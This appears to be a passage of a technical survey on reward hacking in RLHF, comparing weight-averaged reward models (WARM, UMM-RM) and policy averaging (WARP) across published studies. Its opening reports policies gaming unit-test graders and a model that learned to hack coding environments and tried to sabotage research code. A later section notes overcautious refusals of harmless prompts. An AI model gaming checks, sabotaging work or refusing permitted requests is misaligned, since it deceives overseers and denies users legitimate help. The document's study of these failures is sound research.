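All of these methods need a learned reward model. In coding and mathematics, developers often use a program as the grader instead, such as a set of unit tests that run the policy's code and check the output. A unit test has no trained weights, so WARM has nothing to average. Running the same test several times doesn't help, because it makes the same mistake each time.

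Policies exploit these graders too. For example, a policy may write code that returns the expected outputs for the tested cases without solving the general problem. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a pre-trained model information about reward hacking, then trained it on a selection of the company's real coding environments. The model learned to hack them and also began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage the code for the research paper. Because the team told the model about hacking, the experiment doesn't show how often a model would discover such methods on its own.

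IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that models find more of these shortcuts as they become more capable, even as their real performance improves. NIST, the US standards agency, advises developers to design training tasks so that unintended solutions don't earn a high reward.

A developer can still combine the results of several programs, as a prediction ensemble combines scores. Requiring code to pass two independently written sets of tests is a version of the worst-case rule. It catches a trick that works on only one set, but not one that exploits something neither set checks.

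## What have other groups found when testing weight-averaged reward models?

In tests by other groups, averaging the weights of several reward models usually produced better policies than a single reward model did. Of three studies that allow a comparison with prediction ensembles, one found little difference, one mostly favoured weight averaging, and one favoured ensembles every time.

### Averaging over repeated rounds of RLHF

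Developers often repeat RLHF in rounds so that the reward model keeps up with the policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested weight averaging in this setting. Each round had three steps:

1. The latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters marked the better response in each pair.
2. A new proxy reward model, starting from the same checkpoint every time, learned from these comparisons.
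3. A policy with 410 million parameters trained against the proxy reward for 6,000 steps, with a very weak KL penalty.

By the fourth round there are four reward models. The team separately tried using only the newest, taking the mean of their scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging their weights. It also tried training one new reward model on the comparisons from every round. The reward models had 70 million parameters in the main experiments and 160 million in a follow-up. The team ran most methods with eight different random seeds.

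In the study's first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, averaging weights and averaging scores both did much better, but they differed significantly from each other only at intermediate KL, and neither improved on the newest reward model alone. All the methods performed about equally up to 50 nats. Between 50 and 200 nats, the reward model trained on the pooled data gave the best policies.

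This is a harder test of weight averaging than the original, in which every reward model learned from the same comparisons. Here, each model learned from a different policy's responses, which can leave the models' weights too far apart to average well. The scoring layer was also randomly initialized, and the study mentions no linear probing.

The older reward models are also out of date. Suppose the third policy learns to pad its answers because padding raises the proxy reward. The next set of comparisons will contain padded answers, so the fourth reward model can learn to penalize padding, but the first three may never have seen any. If only the fourth model has learned this penalty, using that model alone applies it in full, while averaging the four models' scores cuts it to a quarter. Under the p² argument, weight averaging would cut it to a sixteenth, although that argument exaggerates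 the effect for models fine-tuned from the same weights. Averaging still did about as well as the newest model, perhaps because it cancelled other errors.

Pooling the data worked best but required more training. Over four rounds, the reward models trained on 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and then 4,000 sets of responses, or 10,000 in total, compared with 4,000 when each trained only on new ones. Since the ways of combining reward models performed similarly, the study recommends choosing between them by the computing resources they need, which favours the weight average over the ensemble.

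That recommendation may not hold for larger reward models. At 160 million parameters, the two ensembles gained the most and, by the fourth round, nearly matched the result for pooled data. The study doesn't report a similar gain for the weight average.

### Merging experts inside one reward model

*UMM-RM* averages weights within a single reward model. It starts from the SFT model, in which feed-forward layers process each token separately, and makes eight copies, called experts, of each feed-forward layer that it converts. One shared expert processes every token, and a small router chooses two, four or six of the other seven for each token. The shared expert supplies 75% of the layer's output, and the chosen experts supply the rest. The copies diverge as the model trains on preference data.

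The method then merges the experts into one ordinary layer with the same split:

merged weights = 0.75 × shared expert + 0.25 × weighted average of the seven routed experts

Calibration on 1,000 comparisons adjusts the weights of the routed experts, which start out equal. It uses a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and at most 200 steps, so the weights probably stay nearly equal, at about 3.6% each. The merged layer is therefore mostly the shared expert, whereas WARM averages its models equally.

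The team compared the method with several baselines, using TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters:

- a single ordinary reward model
- ensembles of four reward models, combined by the mean, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules
- WARM, with three reward models trained at different learning rates

A reward model with 13 billion parameters supplied the gold reward. With the single reward model, the gold reward rose early and then collapsed. With UMM-RM, it rose higher and then fell, but ended well above where it ended with the single model. When the router selected four or six experts, the gold reward was generally higher with UMM-RM than with WARM or any of the three ensembles.

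The advantage was smaller in win rates judged by GPT-4.1 nano. The six-expert version won 36.4% of comparisons with the single model's policy and lost 21.3%; the rest were ties. Against the mean ensemble, it won 22.0% and lost 17.6%, while the four-expert version won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. The study doesn't report win rates for WARM or discuss how it compared with the ensembles.

The single reward model was also a weak baseline. It ranked only 44.6% of the helpfulness test comparisons correctly, which is worse than guessing. WARM may have been at a disadvantage too, because it averaged three models instead of the six in the original experiments.

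Other results from the study suggest that merging is not always what prevents hacking. With six routed experts active, the merged model's gold reward peaked higher but then fell, while the unmerged model's generally kept rising. The team also varied the shared expert's weight. At 0.1, close to an equal average of all eight experts, the proxy reward rose late in training while the gold reward fell. But this weight also affected how the experts trained, so the merge may not have caused the hacking.

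UMM-RM's main advantage over an ensemble is that it is faster to train and run. It took about two hours to train, compared with one hour for a single reward model and four for the ensemble. Once merged, it scored responses as fast as the single model, while the ensemble took four times as long.

### Two studies with opposite rankings

Two studies with Yuchun Miao as first author used WARM as a baseline for new methods. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* introduced EPPO, which penalizes a change in the policy's final layer that accompanies reward hacking. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested InfoRM, a reward model trained to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences.

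Neither study compared WARM with an ensemble directly. GPT-4 compared the policy from each baseline with the policy from the new method, so we can still rank the baselines by how well they did against that policy. The table below covers the model and the three prompt sets that the studies share. It counts a tie as half a win, so a score of 50 would mean that a baseline was as good as the new method. In both studies, the reward models were trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

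| Llama 3 8B, by prompt set | Against EPPO: single model | Against EPPO: mean ensemble | Against EPPO: WARM | Against InfoRM: single model | Against InfoRM: mean ensemble | Against InfoRM: WARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 15.5 | 22.5 | 27.5 | 39.8 | 42.0 | 36.5 |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 16.0 | 22.5 | 29.0 | 18.7 | 29.5 | 26.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, general instructions | 22.0 | 29.5 | 33.0 | 34.8 | 39.4 | 31.2 |

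In the EPPO study, WARM beat the mean ensemble on all three sets of prompts. In the InfoRM study, which also used three sets, WARM did worse than the mean ensemble on all of them and worse than a single reward model on two.

The two studies also disagree in their full results. In the EPPO study, WARM also scored higher than the mean ensemble on summarization, by 6 points. It scored higher than the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted ensembles in four of eight comparisons. Miao and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of prompts, and WARM scored lower than all three ensembles in all 16 combinations. It averaged 28.7, compared with 36.1 for the mean ensemble and 22.9 for a single reward model. WARM scored higher than the single model in 13 of the 16 combinations.

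The rankings may differ partly because the studies compared the baselines with different methods, and a baseline can do well against one method and badly against another. But the training runs probably differed too. On the helpfulness prompts, the single model scored 15.5 against EPPO and 39.8 against InfoRM. EPPO's lead over InfoRM on those prompts was modest, with 40% wins and 21% losses, so a stronger opponent is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If results for the same base model and preference data can vary this much between studies, a 5-point lead for either WARM or the ensemble is weak evidence that it is better.

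### WARM without a KL penalty

Both studies list a KL penalty as a separate baseline, so they apparently ran WARM without one. Because WARM still needs the penalty, the studies may understate how well it works in normal use.

The results from Miao and colleagues also show that a KL penalty helped much more than weight averaging on the two sets of harmlessness prompts, where hacking was worst. Policies often became too cautious on these prompts. One policy, trained with an ordinary reward model, refused to say whether cars imported from Japan or South Korea are more valuable than other imports. Across the four base models, a single reward model with a KL penalty averaged 49 on these two sets, and WARM without a penalty averaged 27. On the other two sets, which mostly test helpfulness, WARM was slightly ahead, at 31 to 28.

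Miao and colleagues also trained policies on two helpfulness prompts for every harmlessness prompt, instead of equal numbers, which lowered the risk of hacking. WARM then scored about 2 points higher than an ensemble on helpfulness and about 2 points lower on harmlessness, so the ensembles' advantage disappeared when there was less hacking to prevent. If WARM were especially good at resisting strong optimization, one would expect the opposite.

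Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, confirmed that WARM keeps errors shared by the reward models it averages. In their test with a 7-billion-parameter model, WARM did not stop a bias in the shared preference data from growing during training.

### Why the tests disagree

| Study | Task | Size of reward models | Models averaged | Compared with | Result for weight averaging |
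|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* | Following instructions | 70 and 160 million | Up to 4 | Newest model alone; ensembles | No better than the newest model; little different from the mean ensemble except at intermediate KL |
| *UMM-RM* | Following instructions | 1.1 billion | 3 | UMM-RM | Generally lower gold reward than UMM-RM with 4 or 6 active experts |
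| *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* | Dialogue and summarization | 8 billion | 6 | Single model; three ensembles of 5 | Ahead of the single model in 4 of 4 comparisons and of the ensembles in 8 of 12 |
| Miao and colleagues | Dialogue | 7 to 8 billion | Several | Single model; three ensembles | Ahead of the single model in 13 of 16 comparisons and of the ensembles in 0 of 48 |
| Hahm and colleagues | Dialogue | 7 billion | Several | Two other robust reward models | Did not stop a shared bias from growing |

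Groups outside Google DeepMind have mostly found that WARM outperforms a single reward model. The main exception is the iterated study, where the single model had the newest data. These groups haven't reliably found that WARM outperforms ensembles.

One difference between the tests is ensemble size, since the original experiments used only two models per ensemble. But WARM still outperformed five-model ensembles in most of the EPPO study's comparisons, so ensemble size alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

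The training data and the KL penalty may matter more. WARM did best when its members shared a dataset and, in the original experiments, when the policy also had a KL penalty. It lost its advantage when the members learned from different policies' responses. It also did worse than the ensembles in the InfoRM study, where hacking was severe and WARM apparently had no KL penalty. However, the EPPO study also seems to have run WARM without a penalty, and there it did better than the ensembles, so this explanation is incomplete too.

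Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. The iterated study repeated its runs with four or eight seeds and found almost no difference between averaging weights and averaging scores. A fairer test would use the same reward models for both methods, tune the KL penalty separately for each, and repeat the runs enough times to detect a difference of a few points.

For now, the stronger reason to choose WARM over an ensemble is that it takes less compute. Whether the saving is worth it depends on which study is closer to the developer's own setting. In the iterated study, WARM lost almost no quality, but in the InfoRM study it scored an average of 7 points below the mean ensemble.

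## How does WARP average policies with each other and with their starting point?

WARM changes the reward model and trains the policy in the usual way, whereas WARP keeps an ordinary reward model and averages policies. It averages them over the course of each training run, then across separate runs, and finally averages the merged policy with the model from which training began. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) designed WARP to earn more proxy reward at a given KL from the SFT model. They treat that KL as a sign of how much the policy has forgotten of its earlier training.

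### The procedure

WARP needs an SFT model, a reward model and a set of prompts. In the steps below, θ stands for all the weights of a network.

1. Set the starting point, θ_init, to the weights of the SFT model.
2. Start M reinforcement learning runs from θ_init. Give each run an anchor, which is a second copy of the weights that also begins at θ_init.
3. At each training step, let the policy write responses, and give each one its reward minus β log( π(y | x) / π_anchor(y | x) ). Update the policy, then move the anchor a small fraction μ of the way towards it.
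4. After T steps, merge the M policies into one by spherical linear interpolation (SLERP).
5. Move θ_init a fraction η of the way towards the merged policy. This is linear interpolation towards the initialization (LITI).
6. Return to step 2 with the new θ_init, for as many iterations as the compute budget allows.
7. After the last iteration, interpolate between the SFT model and the final merged policy, and pick the point with the preferred balance of reward and KL.

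Ramé and colleagues applied this to Gemma 7B, an open Google language model, usually with M = 2, β = 0.1, μ = 0.01 and η = 0.3. Each policy trained for 9,000 steps in the first iteration, 7,000 in the second and third, and 5,000 in the fourth and fifth. With two policies per iteration, the five iterations took 66,000 steps in total, about seven times as many as one ordinary run of 9,000. Policies within an iteration can train in parallel, but each iteration can start only after the previous one ends.

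### An anchor that follows the policy

Ordinary RLHF measures the KL penalty from the fixed SFT model. WARP measures it from an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's own weights:

θ_anchor ← (1 − μ) θ_anchor + μ θ_policy

With μ = 0.01, the starting point makes up 37% of this average after 100 steps and about 1% after 460. If the policy moves at a steady pace, the anchor then trails it by about 100 steps. Ordinary RLHF already keeps a copy of the SFT model in memory to compute the penalty, so replacing that copy with this average adds little overhead.

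Because the anchor moves, the constraint loosens during training. A simplified version shows how. Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *EMAgnet*, describe an earlier method for small games in which the anchor is a geometric average of the policies' probabilities, not an average of weights. Suppose that each step also reached the exact optimum of the penalized objective. The first policy would then be the SFT model's probabilities multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled. The anchor would take on a fraction μ of that exponent, and the next policy would add another r/β to the anchor's share. After n steps, the policy would be

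π_n(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp( (1 + (n − 1)μ) × r(x, y) / β )

An ordinary penalty against the SFT model gives the same policy if its strength is β / (1 + (n − 1)μ). With μ = 0.01, this effective strength falls to half of β by step 101 and to 1/91 of β by step 9,000. Real training takes small gradient steps that fall well short of the optimum, so the penalty loosens more slowly than the formula predicts. But its strength still has no lower limit, and a weaker penalty magnifies the reward model's errors more.

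Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, analyse the small steps directly. If the reward keeps pushing the weights in one direction with constant force, the policy first pulls ahead of the anchor, and then the two move at the same speed. Their formula for the gap implies that this speed is

speed with the moving anchor = speed without a penalty / (1 + αβF/μ)

where α is the learning rate and F measures how strongly the policy's output distribution responds to changes in that direction. A fixed anchor corresponds to μ = 0, which makes the speed zero, so a fixed anchor eventually stops the policy. A moving anchor only slows it down. The length of training therefore takes over part of the role that β has in ordinary RLHF.

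The formula also implies that only the ratio of β to μ matters in the long run. If αβF is 0.04 and μ is 0.01, the policy moves at a fifth of its unpenalized speed. Doubling β or halving μ lowers that fraction to a ninth. Ramé and colleagues likewise found that raising β to 0.2 or lowering μ to 0.005 slowed training, and that both changes slightly improved the trade-off between reward and KL. The agreement is only qualitative, because the formula assumes plain gradient steps and WARP used Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step.

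Ramé and colleagues give another reason for the moving anchor. An average of recent weights often performs better than the latest weights, so the penalty may pull the policy towards a slightly better version of itself. To check this, they tracked the EMA of each policy in runs with a fixed SFT anchor. At a given KL, the EMA's reward was at least as high as the policy's.

Maidment and colleagues found similar benefits in games that a program learns by playing against itself. They compared a moving anchor with a fixed target that gives every action equal probability. The two did about equally well in a version of rock-paper-scissors. When the researchers added a forfeit move that was always the worst choice, the moving anchor did better, because it stopped pulling the policy towards forfeiting once the policy had learned not to forfeit. The anchor was often harder to beat than the latest policy.

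This is weaker support for WARP than it may seem. An SFT model is a far better fixed anchor than random play, so replacing it with a moving anchor helps less. A game's score also has no errors to exploit, so these experiments can't show whether a moving anchor makes reward hacking worse.

Zhang and Ba also question how WARP applies the KL penalty. WARP subtracts one KL term from the reward for the whole response, which penalizes each token (a word or part of a word) for the divergence of all the tokens after it. Zhang and Ba found that penalizing each token only for its own divergence worked better in reasoning and agent tasks, where responses are long.

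### Merging along an arc

Each trained policy has a task vector, which is its weights minus θ_init. Merging two policies means combining their task vectors δ₁ and δ₂ and adding the result to θ_init. With a mixing weight λ and an angle Ω between the vectors, the two kinds of interpolation are

LERP: δ = (1 − λ) δ₁ + λ δ₂

SLERP: δ = [ sin((1 − λ)Ω) δ₁ + sin(λΩ) δ₂ ] / sin Ω

LERP, or linear interpolation, is the plain weight average. It follows the straight line between the ends of the two vectors, which passes inside the circle that both ends lie on, while SLERP follows the circle itself.

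If two task vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), their LERP midpoint is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71. SLERP multiplies each vector by sin 45° / sin 90°, or 0.71, and gives (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1. The LERP midpoint is therefore 29% closer to the starting point than either policy, while the SLERP midpoint is as far from it as they are. For vectors of equal length separated by an angle Ω, the LERP midpoint has cos(Ω/2) times their length.

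The two methods barely differ when the angle is small. In earlier work on supervised fine-tuning, angles between task vectors were typically 40° to 80°, which gives a LERP midpoint between 94% and 77% of full length. Ramé and colleagues found that their policies' task vectors were nearly equal in length and close to 90° apart. They suspect that reinforcement learning produces wider angles because each policy learns from its own responses, whereas supervised runs all imitate the same answers.

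A simple approximation explains why LERP mainly lowers KL and SLERP mainly raises reward. Suppose that reward changes linearly with the weights, and that KL grows with the square of the distance moved, equally in all directions. (The square is the usual approximation for small changes.) If each policy gains G in reward at a KL of K, two policies at right angles give the following:

| | Length of task vector | Reward gain | KL from the start |
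|---|---|---|---|
| Either policy alone | 1 | G | K |
| LERP midpoint | 0.71 | G | 0.5 K |
| SLERP midpoint | 1 | 1.41 G | K |

Under the approximation, LERP keeps the average reward gain and halves the KL. SLERP rescales the same average to full length, which restores the KL and multiplies the gain by 1.41. In the experiments, LERP lowered KL substantially with less effect on reward, while SLERP raised reward and slightly increased KL. Merging more policies (a larger M) also fit the approximation, mostly lowering KL with LERP and raising reward with SLERP.

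At the midpoint, SLERP and LERP point in the same direction and differ only in length, so a developer could get the same merged policy from a plain average by moving 1.41 times as far. Ramé and colleagues tested LERP with this kind of extension, up to twice the full distance. It matched SLERP at low KL but fell behind at high KL. If two policies' task vectors had the same length and angle in every layer, merging them with SLERP or extended LERP would give identical results. The remaining difference must come from variation between layers, from SLERP's unequal weights when merging more than two policies, or from chance.

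WARP applies SLERP to each of Gemma's 28 layers separately, using a different angle for each. SLERP has to work on task vectors instead of full weights because fine-tuning changes the weights so little that two full sets of weights point in almost the same direction. The arc between them is nearly a straight line, and the team confirmed that SLERP on full weights behaves like LERP.

For more than two policies, WARP merges the first two, then merges the result with the third at λ = 1/3, and so on. This preserves length but weights the policies unequally. Three task vectors of length 1 at right angles get weights of 0.61, 0.61 and 0.50, while an equal merge would give each 0.58. With five such vectors, the weights fall from 0.54 for the first two to 0.31 for the last. Ramé and colleagues call the rule "certainly" suboptimal, but the loss in reward is probably small. In the linear approximation,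 the reward gain is proportional to the sum of the weights, which is 2.19 for five policies, compared with 2.24 for an equal merge.

### What separate runs contribute

Averaging checkpoints from one run would take less compute than training several policies, but the team saw no improvement when they averaged checkpoints from steps 6,000 to 9,000 of a single run before applying LITI. As with reward models, checkpoints from one run are probably too similar. WARM varies the training settings between runs, while WARP varies only the order of the prompts. WARP's separate runs still differ enough for averaging to help, because reinforcement learning adds randomness when each policy samples the responses it learns from.

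Two policies trained on the same prompts and the same reward model have nearly perpendicular task vectors, as random vectors in a space with billions of dimensions almost always are. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon (2026) measured how far from random such vectors are by training two copies of the Qwen3-8B language model with reinforcement learning, one on easier and one on harder tasks for digital agents. The cosine between their task vectors was 0.06 to 0.10, or an angle of 84° to 87°. The cosine was well above the level for random updates of the same kind and grew during training, so the two runs had learned something in common.

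A small shared part can still matter in a merge. If the cosine is 0.08 and the parts the runs don't share are perpendicular, the shared part is 28% as long as each task vector. In the SLERP midpoint it is 38% as long as the merged vector, because averaging shrinks the private parts and SLERP then stretches the whole vector. This could be one reason that merging raises the reward. But because both policies trained against the same reward model, the shared part may also contain ways of exploiting it, and SLERP would strengthen those too.

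Evidence is mixed on whether policies trained by reinforcement learning merge well. According to *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026), they merge better than models from other kinds of post-training, whatever the merging method or base model. In *Sparsity Curse* (2026), every standard merging method lowered the performance of models trained by reinforcement learning. McClendon found that merging two specialists did about as well as training one model on both sets of tasks, but with only 168 tasks, the test couldn't detect small differences. All three studies concern models trained for different tasks. Merging is easier in WARP because its policies share the same prompts and reward model.

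### Part of the way back

After merging, LITI moves back towards the starting point:

θ_η = (1 − η) θ_init + η θ_merged

Setting η = 1 gives the merged policy, η = 0 gives the starting point, and η = 0.3 keeps 30% of the merged task vector. WiSE-FT does the same for image classifiers. In WARP, moving back toward the starting point is meant to remove a larger share of the KL than of the reward gain.

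Ramé and colleagues support this with an argument about a plot of reward against KL. Draw a straight line on the plot from the SFT model to the merged policy, and write KL(η) and r(η) for the KL and reward at each point of the interpolation. LITI does at least as well as the line if

KL(η) ≤ η × KL(1)

r(η) ≥ (1 − η) × r(0) + η × r(1)

The first condition holds if KL is convex in η, meaning its curve lies below the straight line between its endpoints. The second holds if the reward is concave in η, meaning its curve lies above such a line. Each interpolated policy then lies to the left of the matching point on the line, above it, or both.

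For example, suppose the SFT model has a reward of 0, and the merged policy has a reward of 10 at a KL of 100. At η = 0.3, the matching point on the line between them has a KL of 30 and a reward of 3. If the interpolated policy has a KL of 25 and a reward of 5, it is above the line, which has a reward of only 2.5 at that KL.

The straight line is a weak baseline. A developer could reach any point on it without averaging weights, by sending a fraction η of prompts to the merged policy and the rest to the SFT model. Checkpoints from an ordinary training run usually beat it too, since reward tends to rise fastest at the start. So the argument doesn't show that LITI is better than stopping training earlier. That comparison is the one that matters to a developer, and it requires experiments.

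Ramé and colleagues give a proof for the KL condition, but they assume that the reward is concave because they observed this in their experiments. They describe the assumption as an extension of linear mode connectivity from accuracy to reward.

### A gap in the KL proof

The proof assumes that a network's outputs change linearly with its weights. It then treats the interpolated policy as a mixture of probabilities:

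π_η = (1 − η) π_sft + η π_merged

KL is convex for mixtures like this, and the bound follows. The difficulty is that a language model's network doesn't output probabilities. It outputs logits, which are unbounded scores for each possible next token, and a function called softmax exponentiates them and rescales them to sum to 1. If it is the logits that change linearly with the weights, then interpolating the weights averages the logits, and the resulting policy is a normalized geometric mean:

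π_η ∝ π_sft^(1−η) × π_merged^η

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, prove this equivalence between averaging logits and taking a geometric mean. *Model soups* likewise compares weight averages with averages of logits rather than probabilities. The convexity of KL gives a bound for mixtures, but that bound can fail for geometric means.

An example with two possible responses shows this. Suppose the SFT model gives each response a probability of one half, the tuned policy favours the first, and η = 0.5. The lemma then requires the interpolated policy to have at most half the tuned policy's KL.

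| Tuned policy's probability for the first response | Probability after averaging logits | KL after averaging logits | The lemma's bound | KL of a true mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.750 | 0.131 | 0.184 | 0.082 |
| 0.99 | 0.909 | 0.388 | 0.319 | 0.125 |
| 0.999999 | 0.999 | 0.685 | 0.347 | 0.131 |

The bound holds in the first row and fails in the other two. In the last row, the interpolated policy has almost twice the permitted KL. The tuned policy's logits there differ by 13.8. Halving the difference to 6.9 still makes the first response almost certain, so going halfway back in logits undoes almost none of the change in behaviour.

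The paper's other KL lemma, that LERP reduces KL, has the same gap. It also treats the merge as a mixture to bound the merged policy's KL by the average of the two original policies' KLs. The example applies directly, with the SFT model as one of the two policies.

Treating the interpolated policy as a mixture also conflicts with the other half of the argument. The average reward of a mixture is the average of the two rewards, so the reward curve would be a straight line. The bulge that Ramé and colleagues observed is therefore evidence that the interpolated policies aren't mixtures. A geometric mean can produce a bulge. If the first response in the example earns 1 and the second earns 0, a mixture would earn 0.75, but the interpolated policy in the last row earns 0.999 because the same saturation that violates the KL bound also raises the reward.

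Despite the gap in the proof, the KL that Ramé and colleagues measured was convex in η for every number of merged policies they tried. So the bound held on average for these policies, even if it fails for some prompts or tokens. But they describe the curve as almost linear, so at η = 0.3 the policy would keep not much less than 30% of the merged policy's KL, far more than the 9% that the square approximation predicts. The near-linear curve also means that the KL condition contributes little to LITI's advantage over the straight line. Most of that advantage comes from the concavity of the reward, which has not been proved.

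### When the conclusion survives anyway

A different argument shows that LITI can beat the straight line even when the KL bound fails. Suppose the tuned policy is the exact optimum of the ordinary penalized objective with penalty strength β. Taking its geometric mean with the SFT model then multiplies the exponent in its formula, r/β, by η, which gives the exact optimum for penalty strength β/η. Liu and colleagues use this result to adjust the penalty strength after training.

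An exact optimum has the highest reward of any policy at its KL. A developer could reach any point on the straight line by choosing at random between the two models, so no point on the line can beat the optimum. In the last row of the table, the lemma's bound is wrong by a factor of two, but the interpolated policy is still better than the line, earning 0.999 at a KL of 0.685 where the line reaches 0.994.

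By the same argument, LITI on its own has no advantage in this ideal case over choosing the right β, because it only recovers policies that a stronger penalty would have produced. The simplified calculation for the moving anchor gives the same family of policies, which training would pass through in turn. If LITI improves on the training run, the improvement must come from something the ideal case leaves out, such as training noise that merging removes. This fits another of the team's findings, that LITI gained much less when they applied it to a single policy than when they first merged two.

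A language model generates text token by token, and averaging the logits at each token only approximates the geometric mean over whole responses. Averaging weights is a further approximation. Liu and colleagues found that it worked but performed worse than averaging logits. However, it requires running only one model, while averaging logits requires running both for every token, which doubles the time and memory.

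### Starting the next iteration

LITI's output becomes θ_init for the next iteration, and all the new policies and their anchors start there. After the first iteration, the KL penalty is therefore no longer measured against the SFT model, even at the start of training. Ramé and colleagues report that both reward and KL rose with each iteration.

How far the weights move depends on whether successive iterations move them in the same direction. For example, if each merged task vector has length 1 and η is 0.3, the fifth merged policy is 2.2 units from the SFT model when all the vectors point the same way, and 1.17 units when they are all at right angles to each other. After the first iteration, only the final interpolation, in step 7, pulls the policy directly back towards the SFT model. The team also tried using the SFT model as the target of LITI in later iterations and got a similar trade-off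 between reward and KL. They kept the current starting point as the target so that η could stay the same in every iteration.

SLERP also helps keep the meaning of η constant. With η = 0.3, using LERP to merge five perpendicular task vectors of length 1 would give an average of length 0.45 and a step of only 0.13. With SLERP, the step is 0.3 for any number of policies.

Ramé and colleagues also considered a formula from earlier work on merging supervised models, which sets η from the angle between the task vectors:

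η = 2 cos Ω / (1 + cos Ω)

At 60° this gives 0.67, but at 90° it gives zero, which would discard everything the policies had learned. The formula in effect treats whatever the runs don't share as noise. That assumption can't hold for WARP, where the policies had all gained reward even though their task vectors were nearly perpendicular.

The team therefore chose η by experiment. They compare it to a learning rate because the M runs together determine the direction of the update and η sets the size of the step. In the second iteration, starting from η = 0.3 gave a better trade-off than starting from η = 0.5 at KL values below 65, and a worse one above that. Small steps suit developers who can run many iterations, but larger steps may work better if they can run only a few.

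## Does WARP prevent reward hacking or only limit drift?

WARP's policies earned more proxy reward at a given KL from the SFT model than ordinary training, and they did better in side-by-side comparisons with other models. Ramé and colleagues couldn't measure directly whether the policies exploited the reward model less, because they had no stronger reward model to check against. They relied mainly on KL, which is an unreliable sign of hacking. They did measure response length, which is one exploit, and later iterations were worse on it than the first at the same KL.

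### What each stage added

The team trained Gemma 7B on conversation prompts with a version of REINFORCE, using 128 responses per step. They measured proxy reward and KL every 100 steps. The rewards below are negative, but only the differences between them matter, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary.

With no KL penalty, the reward rose very quickly, but KL reached 200 nats within about 1,000 steps. The team stopped any run that reached this limit. With the SFT model as a fixed anchor, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 for β = 0.1 and −0.46 for β = 0.01. The run with the EMA anchor and β = 0.1 matched the better of these two at low KL, then reached higher rewards.

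Merging two such policies with SLERP gave a higher reward than either policy had alone, at a slightly higher KL. Applying LITI to the merged policy with several values of η traced a curve of reward against KL that lay above both training runs. Longer training helped even at low KL, if the team then used a smaller η. Merging up to five policies raised the curve further, with little variation across five experiments. Repeating the whole procedure improved the curve in each of five iterations, but by less each time.

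All of these are improvements in proxy reward at a given KL. WARP doesn't cap the total drift, since each iteration reached a higher KL than the one before. A developer who wants a low KL has to choose a policy closer to the SFT model at the end.

### Side-by-side comparisons

The team also compared its policies with three open models from Mistral AI, on prompts held out from training. Each comparison scored 1.5 if the Gemma policy's answer was much better, 1 if better, 0.5 if slightly better and 0 for a tie, with negative scores when the Mistral model won. The table gives the average scores and the total number of training steps used to produce each policy.

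| Policy | Training steps | Against Mistral 7B v1 | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.0 release | – | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 7B 1.1 release | – | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| REINFORCE with EMA anchor | 9,000 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, iteration 1 | 18,000 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, iteration 2 | 32,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, iteration 3 | 46,000 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
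| WARP, iteration 4 | 56,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, iteration 5 | 66,000 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The fairest baseline is the REINFORCE run with an EMA anchor, because it differs from WARP only in the merging, interpolation and repetition. Against Mixtral, this run scored 0.07 and WARP's third iteration scored 0.18, with more than half of the gain coming in the first iteration. If every judgement were "better" or "worse", the policy's lead in wins over losses would have grown from 7 to 18 percentage points. The gain is real but moderate, and it took about five times as many training steps. The team didn't report a comparison for a policy with a fixed SFT anchor, so the table doesn't show whether the moving anchor itself improved quality.

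After the third iteration, the scores stopped rising even though the proxy reward kept increasing. This is expected near the top of an overoptimization curve, where raising the reward further no longer improves quality. Alternatively, the policies may have reached the limit of what a 7-billion-parameter model could learn from these prompts. The declines of one or two hundredths are too small to show that quality had begun to fall, especially without error bars.

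Ramé and colleagues also ran the third-iteration policy on standard benchmarks and compared it with the Gemma 1.1 release.

| Benchmark | Gemma 7B 1.1 | WARP, iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 55.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 25.6 | 31.0 |
| MBPP (coding) | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 53.1 | 58.8 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 56.4 | 57.6 |

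These gains can't be credited to WARP alone. Gemma 1.1 is a separately trained release that may have used different fine-tuning data, reward models and training algorithms. Isolating WARP's effect would require scores for the SFT model it started from and for the REINFORCE baseline. Without the SFT model's scores, the benchmarks also can't show how much the policy forgot during training, which the team uses KL to estimate.

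### The missing control reward

The WARM experiments used a larger reward model to check the policies for hacking. For WARP, Ramé and colleagues trained the policies on their largest reward model, so they had no stronger one to use as a control. They acknowledge that this reward model is accurate only at low KL and that a policy can hack it at higher KL, which is why they added side-by-side comparisons and benchmarks.

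The WARP experiment was not designed to show whether the control reward peaked higher or fell later with WARP. Training a second set of policies on a smaller reward model and keeping the largest one as the control would have shown this, though those policies would probably have been worse assistants.

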